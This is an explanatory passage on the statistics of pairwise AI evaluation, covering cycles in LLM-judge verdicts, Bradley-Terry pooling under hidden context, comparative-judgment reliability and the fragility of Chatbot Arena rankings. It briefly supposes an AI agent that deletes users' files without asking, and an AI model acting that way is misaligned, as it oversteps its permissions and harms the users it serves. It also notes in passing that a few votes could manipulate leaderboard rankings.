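The three cycles are A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E. The largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd, which is 5 here, and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares the two numbers:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

A single verdict caused all three cycles because it reversed the order of the two systems furthest apart. If the judge had instead preferred E to D, the result would have been a slightly different order with no cycles.

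To interpret the value of 0.4, we need to know how a random judge would score. The three verdicts in a triad can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a random judge makes a quarter of triads circular on average, or 2.5 out of ten. By this measure, the judge in the example was slightly less consistent than a random one, even though nine of its ten verdicts fit one order. ζ is therefore not very informative for a tournament of only five systems. In large tournaments, the maximum number of circular triads approaches a quarter of all triads, so ζ is close to 0 for a random judge.

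Even a perfect ζ of 1 is not evidence of good judgment. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, provided no two answers had the same length.

### Noise, shifting criteria and disagreement

Cycles can come from noise, from a judge whose criteria shift between pairs, or from pooling judges who disagree. Noise mostly causes cycles among systems of similar strength. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct and a judge compares each pair once. If A has a 55% chance of beating B and B has a 55% chance of beating C, the three verdicts form a cycle about 24% of the time, nearly as often as with coin flips. If both chances are 90%, a cycle appears only about 2% of the time. An evaluator can remove cycles caused by noise by repeating each comparison and taking the majority.

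Repeating the comparisons doesn't help when the judge's criteria depend on the pair. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who picks the more intelligent of two job applicants, but picks the more experienced one when their test scores are close, because the tests are imprecise. An employer who ignores differences of up to three points might have three applicants with scores of 120, 123 and 126 and with six, four and two years of experience. This employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third on experience, but the third to the first on intelligence. Someone judging AI answers could do the same by ignoring a difference of one factual error and choosing on style. If the answers with more errors are better written, this judge prefers three errors to two and two to one, but prefers one error to three.

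To find out whether people choose this way, Tversky offered Harvard undergraduates gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed each prize as a number but its probability only as a sector of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore. In a preliminary session, eight of 18 students tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. These eight then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant margin. One student preferred each gamble to its neighbour with the smaller prize in 75–85% of trials, but preferred the last gamble to the first in 85%. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their own choices satisfied it. Because he selected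 participants who had already shown the pattern, the experiment shows that stable cycles occur but not how common they are.

Pooling can produce a cycle even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank three systems as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each majority is two to one. Every system wins three of its six comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It would also give them equal scores if the judges had no preferences and voted at random, so the scores don't show that each judge has a clear favourite.

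The same arithmetic applies to one person whose ranking changes from day to day. That person's averaged choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity even though their preferences were never circular at any one moment, which makes Tversky's result harder to interpret.

An evaluator can often separate these causes by repeating comparisons enough times to average out noise, then computing ζ for each judge and for the pooled majorities. If each judge is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle, the judges disagree with one another. A judge whose own preferences still form cycles is probably using more than one criterion.

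### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

Xu and colleagues tested LLM judges on AlpacaEval by counting, for four sets of three models, the instructions on which each judge's preferences were intransitive. GPT-4-Turbo's were intransitive on 4–8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% for all four sets, close to the 25% expected from random choices. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles appeared on instructions where order made no difference, so position effects can't explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles.

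These cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. Across all 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore held for whole models, but the gaps between models didn't add up as they would on a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

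Small mismatches like this changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and ranked all the models by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average only 61% held the same position in any two. Some of these changes are probably sampling error, since two nearly equal models can swap places by chance. Either way, a difference of one or two places in a ranking based on one baseline is weak evidence that the higher-ranked model is better.

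Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every model with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. With AlpacaEval's correction for length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%, and the Spearman correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. The number of model pairs ordered differently from Arena fell from 17 to 13, out of 190. The tournament requires many more comparisons, since adding a twentieth model to a leaderboard takes 19 sets instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduce this to about five, with almost no loss of accuracy, by choosing opponents whose scores are close to the new model's current estimated score.

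A round-robin tournament averages the inconsistencies in a judge's preferences over many opponents, so no single opponent determines the ranking. The judge's preferences can still be intransitive, and the scores still depend on which models are in the tournament.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* aims to remove inconsistent data before fitting the scores. The study used 400 prompts, made up of the 80 MT-Bench questions and four paraphrases of each. For every prompt, a judge model compared the answers of 20 models in all 190 pairs. The researchers counted cycles of three or four models, including cycles in which some of the comparisons were ties. Prompts with more cycles tended to produce rankings further from Arena's, with either GPT-5 or the smaller open-weight model M-Prometheus-14B as the judge.

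In each subject category, the researchers then kept the half of the prompts with the fewest cycles. They measured error as a distance from Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 with Prometheus. Each judge's ranking improved in five of the eight categories. With GPT-5, nearly all of the average gain came from two categories, writing and extracting information from text, and the ranking for humanities got worse.

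Filtering out prompts that produce cycles also changes what the ranking measures. A prompt may produce cycles because the judge is careless, because the answers are equally good, or because they are good in different ways. A question that pits frankness against tact could easily produce cycles for the last reason. Dropping it makes the remaining judgments fit a single ranking better but removes evidence about how the models handle that conflict.

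### Consistent within a run, or stable between runs

A judge can be free of cycles and still give a different ranking every time, for example if it picks a random order at the start of each run and answers every comparison according to it. A judge can also repeat the same cycles in every run, so that its final ranking never changes. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both cycles and the stability of the ranking across runs for three small open-weight models based on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

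The models compared pairs of households that had applied for homelessness services, choosing the more vulnerable one, and pairs of emergency patients, choosing the one a doctor should see first. The data consisted of three sets of 325 to 698 households and one set of 500 patients. The researchers ran each model twice on separate random samples of 40% of the pairs. They estimated ζ from the triads in which the model had judged all three pairs, and used Kendall's τ to compare the final rankings from the two runs.

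Values of ζ ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2–5% of triads were circular. Correlations between runs ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets, while Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four and the lowest ζ on three. For the families, Qwen had a ζ of 0.79 and a correlation between runs of 0.93, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for Llama. An evaluator who checked only ζ would therefore choose a different judge from one who checked only the correlation between runs.

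Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they included more cases. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced items, the share should shrink, because most pairs in a longer list are far apart. They conclude that the noise in LLM judgments doesn't depend on the distance between two cases in the way Bradley-Terry assumes. Their test doesn't support this conclusion, because their smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, and a random sample has the same expected share of circular triads whatever its size.

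### Whether cycles matter for the ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistent judges. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict on a pair changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two outputs' scores. A reversal therefore barely changes the log-likelihood when the scores are close, but it is strong evidence of an error when they are far apart. The usual measures of consistency count both kinds of reversal equally.

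To test this, Brocai and Becker had six judge models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. They used human ratings of the same texts as a reference ranking. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Verdicts flipped mostly on close pairs. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

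Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge. Nearly all the violations had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". A judge who can't see small differences should produce this pattern, so it isn't a sign of confused preferences. The violation rate also correlated closely with the flip rate (r = 0.928), which suggests that the two mostly measure the same indecision.

Brocai and Becker then checked which measures predicted how well a judge's ranking matched the human one, using the 12 combinations of judge and dataset:

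| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy of the ranking | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.559 | No |
| Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | 0.245 | No |
| Same verdict in both orders, distant pairs | 0.897 | Yes |
| Share of intransitive triads | −0.608 | No |

The link between a judge's consistency across presentation orders and its agreement with the human ranking can be weak. On the readability texts, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet Gemma's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.676, almost as high as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.691.

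The study supports checking consistency on distant pairs, but it doesn't show that cycles are uninformative. A correlation of −0.608 is fairly large, and with only 12 data points the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The texts also varied widely in quality, which makes a rough ranking easy to recover. The leading models on a public leaderboard are much closer in quality, so the close pairs determine which model ranks first. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more in such cases.

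*Prompt Perturbation* found that more cycles went with larger errors, but it compared prompts for a given judge, whereas Brocai and Becker compared judges. Both findings could be true, since cycles could be a useful warning about a particular prompt and still be a poor way to choose between two judges.

### Estimating how reliable each judge is

When several judges vote, an evaluator can give more weight to the consistent ones. *Who can we trust?* does this by adding a parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

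log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = (θ_A − θ_B) / σ_k

A small σ means the judge's preferences respond sharply to differences in quality. If the gap between A and B is 1.1, a judge with σ = 1 has a 75% chance of preferring A, and a judge with σ = 2 has about a 63% chance. The procedure estimates the scores and the σ values together from the comparisons, without human labels. It needs at least two judges, because with only one, a larger σ has the same effect on the votes as smaller gaps.

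The researchers tried this with eight small open-weight judges on SummEval's news summaries. A judge's estimated reliability, 1/σ, correlated at 0.90 with its freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with its agreement with human ratings. The combined ranking's correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.494 with equal weights to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, but an evaluator without human labels would not have known to choose it.

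The method assumes that there is one correct order and that judges differ only in how accurately they judge it. It therefore can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. For the same reason, when a minority of human voters has different preferences, it can treat their votes as noise and give them less weight.

### What pooling does when people want different things

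Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is or which question the voter was answering. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks the options by their Borda count when every pair is equally likely to come up. An option's Borda count, the basis of an old voting rule, is its average chance of beating the others.

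The Borda winner, which is the system with the most pairwise wins in total, may not be the system that a majority prefers to each rival. Suppose three voters rank the systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and every voter judges every pair. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, but B beats C by five to zero. B has seven wins, A has six and C has two, so the Bradley-Terry model puts B first even though most voters prefer A to either rival. Without C, A would be first. Weak stochastic transitivity holds here, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because A beats C less often than B does.

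B may well be a reasonable choice, since no voter ranks it last. But the example shows that a model's position can depend on which other models a leaderboard includes. Voters could also manipulate the result. If A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to four wins, C would rise to five and A would come first with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport preferences carries over to training on human comparisons.

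Votes also omit how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the few who need it. Suppose including it takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 students and gives 20 units to each of the other 20. The vote goes 80 to 20 against including it, though it would bring an average gain of 3.2 units per student. If the 20 students gained only two units each, including it would bring an average loss of 0.4 units, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

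They also measured the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained reward models on each set and on the two combined, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and the model trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The model trained on both did so in 25.1%, though neither group of workers had been asked to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

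As a remedy, they propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. An evaluator can therefore detect disagreement without knowing who cast which vote. Scoring each answer by the bottom end of its range also reduced the preference for harmful answers, to 13.4% in the best case, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

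Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit pooling can lose. They assume that each user values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, where a parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. Distortion is the highest average value that any option could provide, divided by the average value of what the method picks, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

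(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, a user who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. For large β, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice this minimum. A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the minimum by choosing at random among the options, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the mixture on average. Gölz and colleagues note that their results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which effectively rank by Borda count. The loss on real votes could be much smaller than in these worst cases.

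### Calling the top-ranked model the most aligned

First place on a leaderboard means that a model had the highest average win rate against a particular set of opponents, with a particular mix of voters and prompts. Calling that model "most aligned with human preferences" suggests a stronger claim, which could be that most people prefer it to each of its rivals or that it benefits people most on average. Readers can check the first claim against the table of win rates for each pair, which leaderboards should publish along with the scores. Checking the second requires knowing how much each outcome matters to the people affected, and votes don't contain that information.

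Evaluators can also fit separate rankings for different groups of voters and for different questions. If the same model leads in all of them, combining the votes does little to weaken the claim that it is the favourite. If one model leads among programmers and another among people asking for medical advice, two rankings describe the results better than one.

Averaging judges' votes is the wrong way to settle some disagreements about alignment in the broader sense. If 20 of 100 users object that an agent deleted files without asking, the votes of the 80 who favoured the agent don't show whether those 20 had given permission.

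## Estimating reliability and the number of comparisons needed

Even when judges share one standard and their choices fit one scale, a win rate from a limited number of comparisons will differ by chance from the rate that an unlimited number would give. If p is the true win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when the systems are evenly matched (p = 0.5). In that case, about 2,400 comparisons give a margin of two percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many.

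| Independent comparisons | 95% margin around a 50% win rate | Same margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points | ±69 |
| 600 | ±4.0 | ±28 |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 | ±14 |
| 9,600 | ±1.0 | ±7 |

In November 2026, the leader of Arena's text leaderboard was seven points ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to winning about 51% of direct comparisons between them. If only those comparisons counted, it would take about 9,600 of them for the margin of error to shrink to the size of the lead. Even then, an evaluator would have only an even chance of a clear result, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below the true 51% as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 20,000 comparisons. Estimating the ratings from all the votes together reduces the number of direct comparisons needed, because each model's results against shared opponents also provide evidence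 about the gap.

When a benchmark compares two candidates against a fixed baseline, the difference between their win rates includes the error in both. If both candidates answered the same instructions, the evaluator can subtract one candidate's result from the other's on each instruction and compute the margin of error from those differences. Some instructions favour the baseline regardless of the candidate, and the subtraction removes that shared variation.

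### Repeated prompts and repeated voters

The formula requires every comparison to be a fresh draw, and ten votes on the same two answers are not ten fresh draws. If one answer contains an obvious mistake, most of the ten voters will notice it. Suppose an evaluation has n votes in total, m votes on each prompt, and a correlation of ρ between two votes on the same prompt. The effective number of comparisons is then

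effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 240 prompts, ten votes on each and ρ = 0.2, the 2,400 votes carry about as much information as 857 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points. Recruiting more voters for the same prompts has limited value, because even unlimited votes on each prompt could not raise the effective number above 240 / 0.2, or 1,200. Paraphrases raise the same problem. The 400 prompts in *Prompt Perturbation* came from 80 questions, so they contain less information than 400 unrelated prompts would.

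Repeat voters matter in the same way, because a voter who likes short answers likes them in every comparison. Chatbot Arena's early data averaged fewer than three conversations per participant, so a typical voter had little influence. But about 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a different 20 might have given a different result however many comparisons each made.

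A bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. To bootstrap by prompt, the evaluator randomly draws 240 prompts with replacement from the original 240, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator includes all of a prompt's votes each time it is drawn, then recomputes the win rate or refits the Bradley-Terry model. After repeating this at least 1,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Bootstrapping by judge works the same way, except that the evaluator draws judges and keeps all of each judge's votes.

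The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling prompts estimates how much the result would change with other prompts of the same kind and the same judges, while resampling judges estimates how much it would change with other judges. A claim about both requires resampling both. Resampling individual votes treats them as independent, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. With a panel of four LLM judges, bootstrapping by judge isn't much use because four are too few to represent all the judges someone else might have picked. Publishing each judge's result separately is better.

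### Two reliability coefficients

An interval describes one system or one pair. Education researchers, who often place dozens or hundreds of scripts on a scale, also want one number for the reliability of the whole scale. The usual choice is scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. SSR is therefore the share of that variance left after subtracting the model's estimate of error. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial with 357 portfolios of school design work. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units of log-odds and a typical error of 0.67, so error made up about 5% of the variance and the SSR was 0.95.

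SSR depends on how much the items differ as well as on how precisely the evaluator has measured them. If the scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points and standard errors of 10, the SSR is 0.99. If the
top ten have a standard deviation of only 12 points and the same standard errors, their SSR is 0.31. A leaderboard can therefore separate good models from bad ones almost perfectly and still be unreliable about which of the good ones is best.

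Split-half reliability is easier to interpret. The analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits the Bradley-Terry model to each group's choices, and correlates the two sets of scores. They then repeat the split, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and take the median or mean correlation. Since each group has only half the data, the result underestimates the reliability of the full scale. A common correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a correlation of r into 2r / (1 + r), so 0.79 becomes 0.88. Its derivation strictly applies to tests made up of separate questions, but Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found that the corrected values agreed better with SSR.

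The two coefficients can differ widely. In one unpublished study with nine novice judges, Kinnear and colleagues calculated an SSR of 0.76 and a split-half reliability of 0.26. The judges probably disagreed with one another. SSR takes its error term from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as an independent random draw based on one set of scores. If judges have different standards, the scores also depend on which judges took part. The model's standard errors omit that variation, but split-half reliability reflects it because it compares scores from separate groups of judges.

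The same weakness appears in simulations. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) lists three situations in which SSR can overestimate reliability: judges have different underlying standards, pairs are chosen adaptively in certain ways, or items differ little in quality. All three can occur in AI evaluation, because voters want different things, evaluators pick close match-ups to save effort, and the leading models are nearly equal in quality.

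### How many comparisons per item

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments and found that each item needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90, so a cautious plan would use 14 and 37.

Kinnear and colleagues repeated the exercise with 101 datasets from 41 papers, about a quarter of them from outside education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. SSR exceeded the customary threshold of 0.70 in 95% of the datasets, but split-half reliability did in only 67%. They therefore recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.80. When they computed SSR from half the judges, to make the comparison fair, 32 of the 35 datasets with an SSR above 0.80 also had a split-half reliability above 0.70.

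Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20, which is the figure to compare with Verhavert and colleagues' 14 and 37. Total comparisons divided by the number of items is easy to confuse with comparisons per item. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a guide from RM Compare, which sells comparative-judgment software, contrasts the "10" directly with the older 26–37 and suggests planning for around ten comparisons per item, half of what Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

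More comparisons don't always help. Three of the datasets had an SSR below 0.80 even though each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons. In those three, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and people's tastes in food differ. Arena's voters could be more like those tasters than like examiners who have had the same training.

*On the Bias and Stability* recommends at least 41 comparisons per item for a different purpose, which is to make the SSR itself trustworthy. With that many comparisons in its simulations, the SSR fell no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of cases. Reducing that margin to 0.05 took 72 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.03 took 112. With fewer than 41, the scale may be good enough, but the SSR is not a good way to check.

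These guidelines apply to items that are single texts, such as essays. A language model produces a new output for every prompt, so 37 comparisons of a model would cover at most 37 prompts. The guidelines are more useful when the items are individual outputs, such as 50 critiques of the same piece of code.

### Reliability from random data

Many of the highest reliability coefficients in education came from adaptive comparative judgment, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next pair. Alastair Pollitt developed the method for the portfolio trial. Comparing a very good portfolio with a very poor one adds little information, because the result is nearly certain. If p is the probability that one portfolio beats the other, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. Pollitt's software therefore began with four rounds like those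 of a Swiss chess tournament, where winners meet winners and losers meet losers, and then paired portfolios about 0.67 log-odds units apart. At that distance the better portfolio wins about two times in three, and the comparison provides 90% as much information as one between equal portfolios.

The 28 judges made fewer than 6% of the possible comparisons, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 after 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays.

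Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam research body, suspected that the method itself was producing some of this reliability. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) supported this with simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, reporting that adaptive pairing can give an SSR above 0.8 even when the data are random.

Suppose that 100 essays are equally good and every verdict is a coin toss. After four Swiss rounds, about six essays have won every time and about six have lost every time. The software then gives the lucky essays high scores and pairs them with one another. Suppose one of them wins 11 of its next 20 comparisons, against opponents whose scores are around +1. Based on those comparisons, its score is about 1.2. An essay with the same record against average opponents scores 0.2, so the difference comes entirely from the opponents' scores, which still reflect early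 luck.

Random pairing would soon correct the mistake by comparing the lucky essay with essays from the bottom of the list. It would lose half of those comparisons and move back toward the middle. Adaptive pairing seldom makes those comparisons.

Meanwhile the standard errors stay small, because they depend on how many comparisons each essay has had and how evenly matched the essays in them appear to be. Twenty comparisons between essays with equal scores give a standard error of about 0.45, or 0.2 when squared. If chance alone has spread the scores to a standard deviation of 1, then SSR = (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8, even though the essays don't differ at all.

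Computerised tests that choose questions adaptively don't have this problem. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) explains that test developers fix the difficulty of each question beforehand by trying it on several hundred students. A lucky answer then changes the student's estimated ability but not the difficulty of the next question. In adaptive comparative judgment, both scores in every pair are still being estimated.

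### The same inflation with real examiners

Simulated coin tosses can't show how much inflation occurs with real judges, so Bramley and Sylvia Vitello ran an experiment on 150 English essays from a school exam. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, separate sets of examiners judged adaptive and random pairs. Bramley and Vitello also had every essay in a subset compared with every other essay in it, which let them measure the true spread of scores without adaptive selection.

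The adaptive study reported an SSR of 0.97. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports that the full set of comparisons implied only 0.82, and that the study with random pairs reached 0.70. Vitello and Bramley later revised these two figures to 0.84 and 0.72. The adaptive SSR implied that 3% of the variance was error, when the real share was at least five times as large. The adaptive scale was still more reliable than the random one after the correction, so adaptive pairing may have improved precision as well as exaggerating it.

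Kimbell reports an International Baccalaureate trial in which two panels used adaptive software to rank the same essays on the theory of knowledge. The SSR was 0.95, but the panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64, so the inflated SSR hid how much the panels disagreed. In two earlier studies of mathematics with the same software, the SSR was around 0.9 and the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the material and the judges, perhaps because people agree more about mathematics than about philosophical essays.

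### How the developers responded

Digital Assess, which ran the software, accepted the criticism and investigated. Its researchers Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated 100 items over 40 rounds of judging, varying how much the items differed and how closely the software matched the items in each pair. They found that the SSR was inflated mainly in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. Their remedy was to keep paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds units apart and to ignore the SSR until the judges had completed 12 to 15 rounds, depending on the gap.

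Kimbell raised this with Bramley in 2020. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the bias, with 20 rounds needed for an SSR above 0.9. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result a little more slowly.

The remedy gives up much of the original advantage. At a gap of 1.5, the better item wins 82% of the time, and a comparison provides only about 60% as much information as one between evenly matched items. Advocates had claimed an SSR of 0.94 from 13 comparisons per item. The repaired method needs about 20 to reach 0.9, while random pairing needs 26 to 37, so it still saves comparisons if real judges behave like the simulated ones. However, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, found that their own adaptive algorithm reduced standard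 errors compared with random pairing but ordered the items about equally well.

RM Education later bought the algorithm and adopted the changes in its product RM Compare. The company concedes that the inflation was real. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* cites a 2025 study of spoken language in which SSR values of 0.90 or more came with strong split-half reliability. This is the right kind of check, but the study covers one task and the company citing it sells the product. No More Marking, the largest platform, dropped its own work on adaptive pairing.

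Researchers have since tried to remove the bias of adaptive pairing while keeping its efficiency. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons each. They tested four ways of penalising extreme scores. All four worked well with random pairs, but only one reduced the bias under Swiss pairing, and it is not the one commonly used. They propose a bootstrap to estimate and correct the remaining bias. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer instead use a method from computerised testing, fixing the scores of 140 to 200 reference scripts in advance and comparing each new script only with those. This needed fewer comparisons than random pairing and did not exaggerate the spread of scores.

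### Adaptive pairing in AI evaluations

AI evaluators also choose pairs adaptively. Arena shows close match-ups more often, and Xu and colleagues' tournament, which needs fewer comparisons, matches a new model with opponents near its estimated score. The danger is small for an established model on a large leaderboard, because thousands of votes have averaged out the luck of its first few comparisons. It is greater for a new model, and greatest when an evaluator ranks hundreds of individual outputs with a dozen judgments each, which is similar to the situation in schools.

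An evaluator can measure the problem by running the pairing software on coin tosses instead of real verdicts. If the coin tosses produce an SSR of 0.6, a value of 0.8 from real judges is much weaker evidence of reliability. Another check is to set aside some randomly chosen pairs, including distant ones, and see whether the fitted scores predict the results. If the scale is stretched, favourites win less often than the model predicts, perhaps 75% of the time instead of 90%. The most direct test, used in the International Baccalaureate trial, is to run two adaptive sessions, each with a separate panel.

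### Two votes at the top of Chatbot Arena

Reliability coefficients describe a whole scale, but readers of leaderboards mostly look at first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of Chatbot Arena. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, was enough to put GPT-4-0125-preview in first place instead of GPT-4-1106-preview.

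In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a far weaker model. Vicuna-13b beat it on a request about making installable Python classes, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B beat it on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Upsets like these have the most influence on both Bradley-Terry fits and running Elo scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss counts 0.9 against it, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model.

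Even so, removing two votes can't change a score much. For a model with 5,000 votes and typical opponents, removing two such losses adds about a third of an Elo point, while the standard error of its score is more than five points. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been almost exactly tied before the votes were removed, and their order was effectively random. A leaderboard that ranks models by whether their confidence intervals overlap would have placed them joint first.

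The search also selected the most damaging votes, so the result doesn't estimate how often chance would change the leader. The result is more worrying as a sign of how easily the ranking could be manipulated, because if two votes can decide first place, someone who can recognise the models and cast a few dozen votes could decide it too.

### Publishing the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. It named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. It also reported that in experiments on the real site, submitting several variants brought an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

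Publishing only the highest of several scores inflates the result. Suppose a developer submits ten variants, all with a true score of 1,400, and each gets 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each score is about 7.8 points. By chance, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer will publish a score of about 1,412. The expected gain is about 4 points with two variants and about 17 with 50. This happens even when every vote is fair, because the Bradley-Terry model does not account for the selection.

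Arena replied that the 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily, not from anything on the site. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain from ten variants, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, far more than a model has after 2,000 votes.

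Variants can also really differ, and then part of the gain is real. Arena argues that testing variants is beneficial because it helps developers find their best model. That holds if "best" means the version voters like most. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was such a version, and users could not download it.

Arena also disputed the experiments with identical models. In the example it cites, two copies scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, so the difference was well within chance. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who could publish only the 1,069 would still gain several points from noise.

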